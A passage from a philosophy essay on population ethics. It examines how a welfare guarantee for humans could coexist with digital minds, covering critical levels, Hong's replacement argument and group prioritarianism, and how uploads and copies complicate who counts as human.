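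The loophole doesn't extend to killing people if officials measure welfare over whole lives. Someone killed at thirty has usually had much less than a good enough life, and that shortfall still counts after their death. Measuring only people's present condition would remove this protection, because the dead have no present condition.

Counting the people who have enough, instead of those who don't, doesn't close the loophole either. Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, notes that minimising the number of people below the line and maximising the number at or above it are equivalent only when the population is fixed. When it can vary, maximising the number who have enough would have us create 100 humans and leave nothing for digital minds. It also ranks eleven humans at the line and a thousand in misery above ten at the line and nobody in misery.

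### Critical levels

Economists who compare populations of different sizes distinguish a neutral life from a critical level. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, define a neutral life as one that is neither better nor worse, for the person who leads it, than a life without any experiences. They set its welfare at zero. The critical level, at which adding a person is neutral for the outcome as a whole, can be higher. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of

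wᵢ − α

over everyone who exists, where α is the critical level. If α is zero, this is total utilitarianism, which leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Ten people at 1,000 have 10,000 points between them, and 20,000 people at 1 have 20,000. With α at 100, the ten people contribute 9,000 and the 20,000 contribute −1,980,000.

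Basili and colleagues credit Iwao Hirose with an early suggestion, in 2016, for extending sufficientarianism to populations of different sizes. In *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021) developed a class of principles that measure each person's gains and losses from the threshold, so that the threshold also serves as a critical level. In the two-sum ranking described earlier, each person then contributes g(wᵢ) − g(θ). B is the sum for people below the threshold and is compared first, and A is the sum for everyone else. In the table, g is the square root and the threshold is 100, so g(θ) is 10.

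| Next generation | B | A | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten humans at 121 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| No humans | 0 | 0 | 2, tied |
| Ten humans at 100 | 0 | 0 | 2, tied |
| A thousand humans at 144 and one at 81 | −1 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Nine humans at 121 and one at 81 | −1 | 9 | 5 |

This ranking gives us a reason to have children who will live above the line, which minimising shortfall does not. But a thousand excellent lives can't make up for one life at 81, so an empty world is still better than almost any realistic human future. The reason to have children also disappears if a total utilitarian second stage holds every human at exactly 100. In the same economists' more general ranking, the critical level for people who have enough can be below the line, in which case ten humans at 100 are better than none. Even then, each person below the line counts against an outcome, so an empty world is better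 than a world with one person at 99.

A high critical level causes another problem, and *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls it a "double-edged sword". With α at 100, twenty extra people at 90 contribute −200, while one extra person in torment at −50 contributes −150. Creating the tormented person is then better than creating the twenty who would enjoy their lives, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Total human shortfall gives the same answer, because the twenty people add 200 points to it and the tormented person adds 150.

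We could also replace the single critical level with a range, say from 0 to 100. Adding a human at 80 would then make the outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. This fits John Broome's remark that we often think of adding a person to the world as ethically neutral. The first stage would also no longer count the birth of someone who will live at 99 as making the outcome worse. But the second stage applies only when options tie, and options that we can't compare don't tie, so the two-stage rule would often give no answer.

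How the range treats its endpoint also matters, because the rule tends to put humans exactly there. Bossert and colleagues show that two theories often treated as equivalent can disagree about adding such a person. Under critical-band utilitarianism, adding her is at least as good as not adding her if this holds at every critical level in the interval. It does, because she adds no value at a critical level of 100 and some value at every lower one, so her birth is an improvement. Under critical-range utilitarianism, adding her is better only if it is better at every level. It isn't better at 100, so the two outcomes are not comparable.

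### A threshold for the population

*Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* proposes two kinds of threshold for comparing populations, human or not: the level at which an individual flourishes as a member of its species, and a viable population size. We can adapt this to the human guarantee by adding a target population of, say, ten humans.

The two thresholds need a common scale. If the population target always took priority, ten humans in agony would be better than nine who flourish. If individual shortfall always took priority, the loophole would remain. Suppose instead that each missing human, up to the target of ten, counts as a shortfall of k points. Having a child when the population is below the target then replaces a shortfall of k with one of 100 − w, where w is how well the child will live. This is an improvement if w is above 100 − k.

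With k at 60, the first stage favours any birth that brings the population closer to ten, as long as the child's welfare will be above 40. A world without humans has a shortfall of 600 points, compared with 1 point for the generation that includes someone like Edith. The first stage gives no reason to go beyond ten, so it doesn't encourage humans to crowd out digital minds. Somebody has to choose both k and the target of ten, and a large k would justify creating people with poor lives to keep the population up. This still seems the simplest way to close the loophole without requiring endless population growth.

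### Hong's replacement argument

The loophole is a problem for a rule that gives humans special protection, but Hong argues that most theories without such protection also favour a world without humans. He assumes that the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. He uses the term "beneficent replacement" for the claim that this exchange always improves the world.

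Suppose 100 humans use all the universe's resources, and ten super-beneficiaries replace each human in turn until there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each replacement makes the world better, and "better than" is transitive, the world without humans is the best in the series. The table compares one human at 100 with ten super-beneficiaries at 10,000 each.

| How the theory measures value | With the human | With the ten super-beneficiaries |
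|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 100,000 |
| Sum of square roots (prioritarian) | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same, ignoring welfare above 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Average welfare, after one exchange among 100 humans | 100 | About 1,008 |

Ignoring welfare above the human maximum doesn't block the exchange, because ten minds still count for more than one. A critical level would block the exchange only if it were far above even super-beneficiaries' welfare. Hong points out that people who accepted such a level should want everyone to go extinct.

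A strict person-affecting view blocks the argument, since no existing person gains from the exchange. But Hong thinks the view has to treat worlds with different people as incomparable. Suppose the human world and a mixed world were equally good. Making one super-beneficiary in the mixed world happier would then make it better than the human world without being better for anyone in the human world, which the view rules out. If the worlds are incomparable, the view gives us no reason to prefer a future with humans to one without them.

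### Group prioritarianism

Hong's solution is to apply diminishing value to the welfare of groups. He calls the view group prioritarianism, and its formula for the value of an outcome is

g(W_s) + g(W_h)

where W_s is the total welfare of super-beneficiaries, W_h is the total welfare of humans, and g rises more and more slowly. The more a group already has, the less another point for it adds. Hong supports this with cases such as a new mall that would benefit 1,000 people slightly but wipe out the polar bears. Many people would object even if the mall increased total welfare.

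If g is the square root, and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division maximises √(1,000y) + √x, where x is the percentage that goes to humans and y is the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries. The total is highest when the last unit given to each group adds the same value. This happens when y is 1,000 times x, so humans get about 0.1 percent. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans get about 0.01 percent, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If g is the natural logarithm, each group gets half, whatever the difference in efficiency. Hong doesn't claim to know which function is right.

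The running example shows how this differs from the two-stage rule. The table uses the square root, assumes that humans share equally, and leaves out the welfare of earlier generations.

| Total units | Each human, two-stage rule | Each human, group prioritarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | About 1,960 |

The two views agree exactly between 600 and 50,100 units. Below that range the two-stage rule protects humans much better, and above it group prioritarianism gives them a share of growth. But group prioritarianism doesn't guarantee any individual a minimum. If there were 100 humans instead of ten, they would get about 167 of the 1,000 units, and each would live at about 17. Under this view, human population growth can't take everything from digital minds, because humans bear most of its effects.

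Hong admits that the view can favour a small, privileged group over a much larger group that is badly off. When 4,950 digital minds live at about 9 points and ten humans at 100, a point for a human counts nearly seven times as much as a point for a digital mind. Hong accepts this kind of result for the sake of human survival. People who give priority to the worst-off digital minds will find it hard to accept.

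### Replacement over generations

The two-stage rule forbids killing a human to make room for digital minds, as long as her early death would leave her without a good enough life. But suppose ten humans live full lives at 100 points each, and only nine are born to succeed them. The ten units that the missing human would have used give digital minds 500 points, whereas she would have had 100. The second stage counts this and each further reduction as an improvement, until no humans are left. The rule therefore protects every human who exists but favours the end of humanity. Only something like the population threshold prevents this.

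Group prioritarianism gives the opposite answer if we count only the current generation. With 1,000 units and every human at 100, going from ten humans to nine lowers the total value by about 0.4. The largest drop, about 8.9, comes from going from one human to none.

Hong still has to explain why the human group should count once it is gone. If more groups always meant more value, we could improve the world by oppressing bald people slightly until they became a separate group, since √500 + √500 (about 45) is more than √1,000 (about 32). To avoid this, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable. Humans already exist, so every possible future contains the human group, even one in which humans die out. A future in which humans and super-beneficiaries live together is therefore comparable with one in which super-beneficiaries have replaced humans, and Hong thinks the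 first is better. A future with humans alone is not comparable with either, so the view gives us no reason to create super-beneficiaries. It also implies that forming a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse, which Hong concedes is unappealing.

A more serious difficulty is that Hong counts the welfare of past generations as part of a group's total. He welcomes this because it supports reparations to groups whose ancestors suffered. But super-beneficiaries, unlike humans, have no past generations to count. Suppose past humans enjoyed a million points. The last human's 100 points then add only 0.05 to the total value, while giving her ten units to digital minds adds about 1.1. Replacing her therefore increases the total value until digital minds have accumulated about 25 million points. Hong could count only present and future welfare, but he would lose his argument for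 reparations.

The view also depends on how minds are divided into groups. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and total utilitarianism if all minds form one group. Hong suggests looking for features that explain large gaps in welfare, as the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries does. He adds that such a gap isn't necessary, since humans living among many AI systems at the same level of welfare could still be a minority with a claim to their own schools and hospitable planets. He also argues that we can't identify the relevant groups without consulting our judgements about who should get what. That is reasonable, but it means the theory gives no independent reason to someone who doubts that humans should get a special share.

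### Uploads, copies and enhanced humans

All this assumes we can tell who is human. Iris, one of the ten humans, has her brain scanned in a process that destroys it. A computer then runs a mind that remembers her life, loves her friends and wants to finish her novel. Whether this upload keeps her guarantee depends on the test for membership, which could be a living human body, descent from humans, or continuity of memory and character with a human who already had the guarantee.

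| Case | Biology | Descent | Continuity with a living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child born next century | Yes | Yes | No |
| One upload of Iris | No | Yes, if copying counts | Yes |
| A thousand copies of the upload | No | Yes, if copying counts | All, one or none |
| Iris after gradual enhancement | Up to a disputed point | Yes | Yes, if each change preserves enough of her |
| A digital child designed by two uploads | No | Yes, if design counts | No |

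A biological test is the easiest to apply, but Iris would lose her guarantee under it because of what her mind runs on, even though she may think and feel as she always did. Uploading would then be dangerous for anyone without private means. Under a continuity test, she keeps the guarantee, and if she is as efficient as other digital minds after uploading, she needs only 2 units to reach the line instead of 10.

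That saving is also a danger, because it would lead a total utilitarian second stage to favour pressing people to upload. If all ten humans uploaded, digital minds would gain 80 units, or 4,000 points. Whether uploading breaks the first stage's guarantee depends on whether the upload is still Iris. If it is somebody else, scanning killed her, and her life may have fallen short of good enough. Until people can agree on whether an upload is the same person, nobody should lose any part of the guarantee for refusing to upload.

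Suppose the upload makes a thousand copies of itself. Bringing them all to the line would take 2,000 units. The other nine humans need 90, so the remaining 910 could support only 455 copies, with nothing left for anyone else. A guarantee for humans alone would then fail in the same way as a guarantee for every mind. We can't use descent to choose between the copies, and we can't use continuity either, at least at the moment of copying, since each copy remembers Iris's life equally well. They can't all be the same person as Iris, because they are different from one another.

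If the copies shared Iris's single claim to 2 units, each would live at a tenth of a point. It would be better to let Iris name one successor before copying, and to treat the other copies as new digital minds whose maker must provide for them. The successor is no more truly Iris than the others, but because Iris can name only one, copying no longer multiplies guarantees.

Gradual enhancement is the hardest case for the biological test. If Iris instead replaced 1 percent of her brain with electronics each year, no single operation would plausibly end her humanity, but after a century she would have no biological brain left. A legal limit at 50 percent would give someone at 49 percent a reason to refuse an implant that repaired stroke damage. The limit would also fit badly with Bostrom and Shulman's idea that a fantastically good life includes the option of becoming something beyond human,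 because people would lose the guarantee by taking an option it gave them. Continuity works better in this case, though a series of small changes could eventually leave someone with none of Iris's memories or concerns.

Group prioritarianism faces the same question on a larger scale. If all ten humans upload and still count as the human group, both groups gain 50 points per unit, and the square-root formula gives each group half of the 1,000 units, which raises the human group's share from 100 to 500. If efficiency determines membership, the uploads join the super-beneficiaries and the human group has no living members. Hong's suggested test favours grouping by efficiency, while his concern for a group's history favours keeping uploads with the people they came from.

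No single test gives acceptable results in all these cases. A continuity test leaves out future children, a biological test leaves out uploads, and a descent test includes every copy. The guarantee could instead cover everyone born to humans and let each person keep one claim through uploading or enhancement. This would protect a child born next century and one successor to Iris, but not a digital child whom two uploads designed and raised as their own. If everyone eventually uploaded and had only digital children, the guarantee would end with the last upload of a person born to humans.
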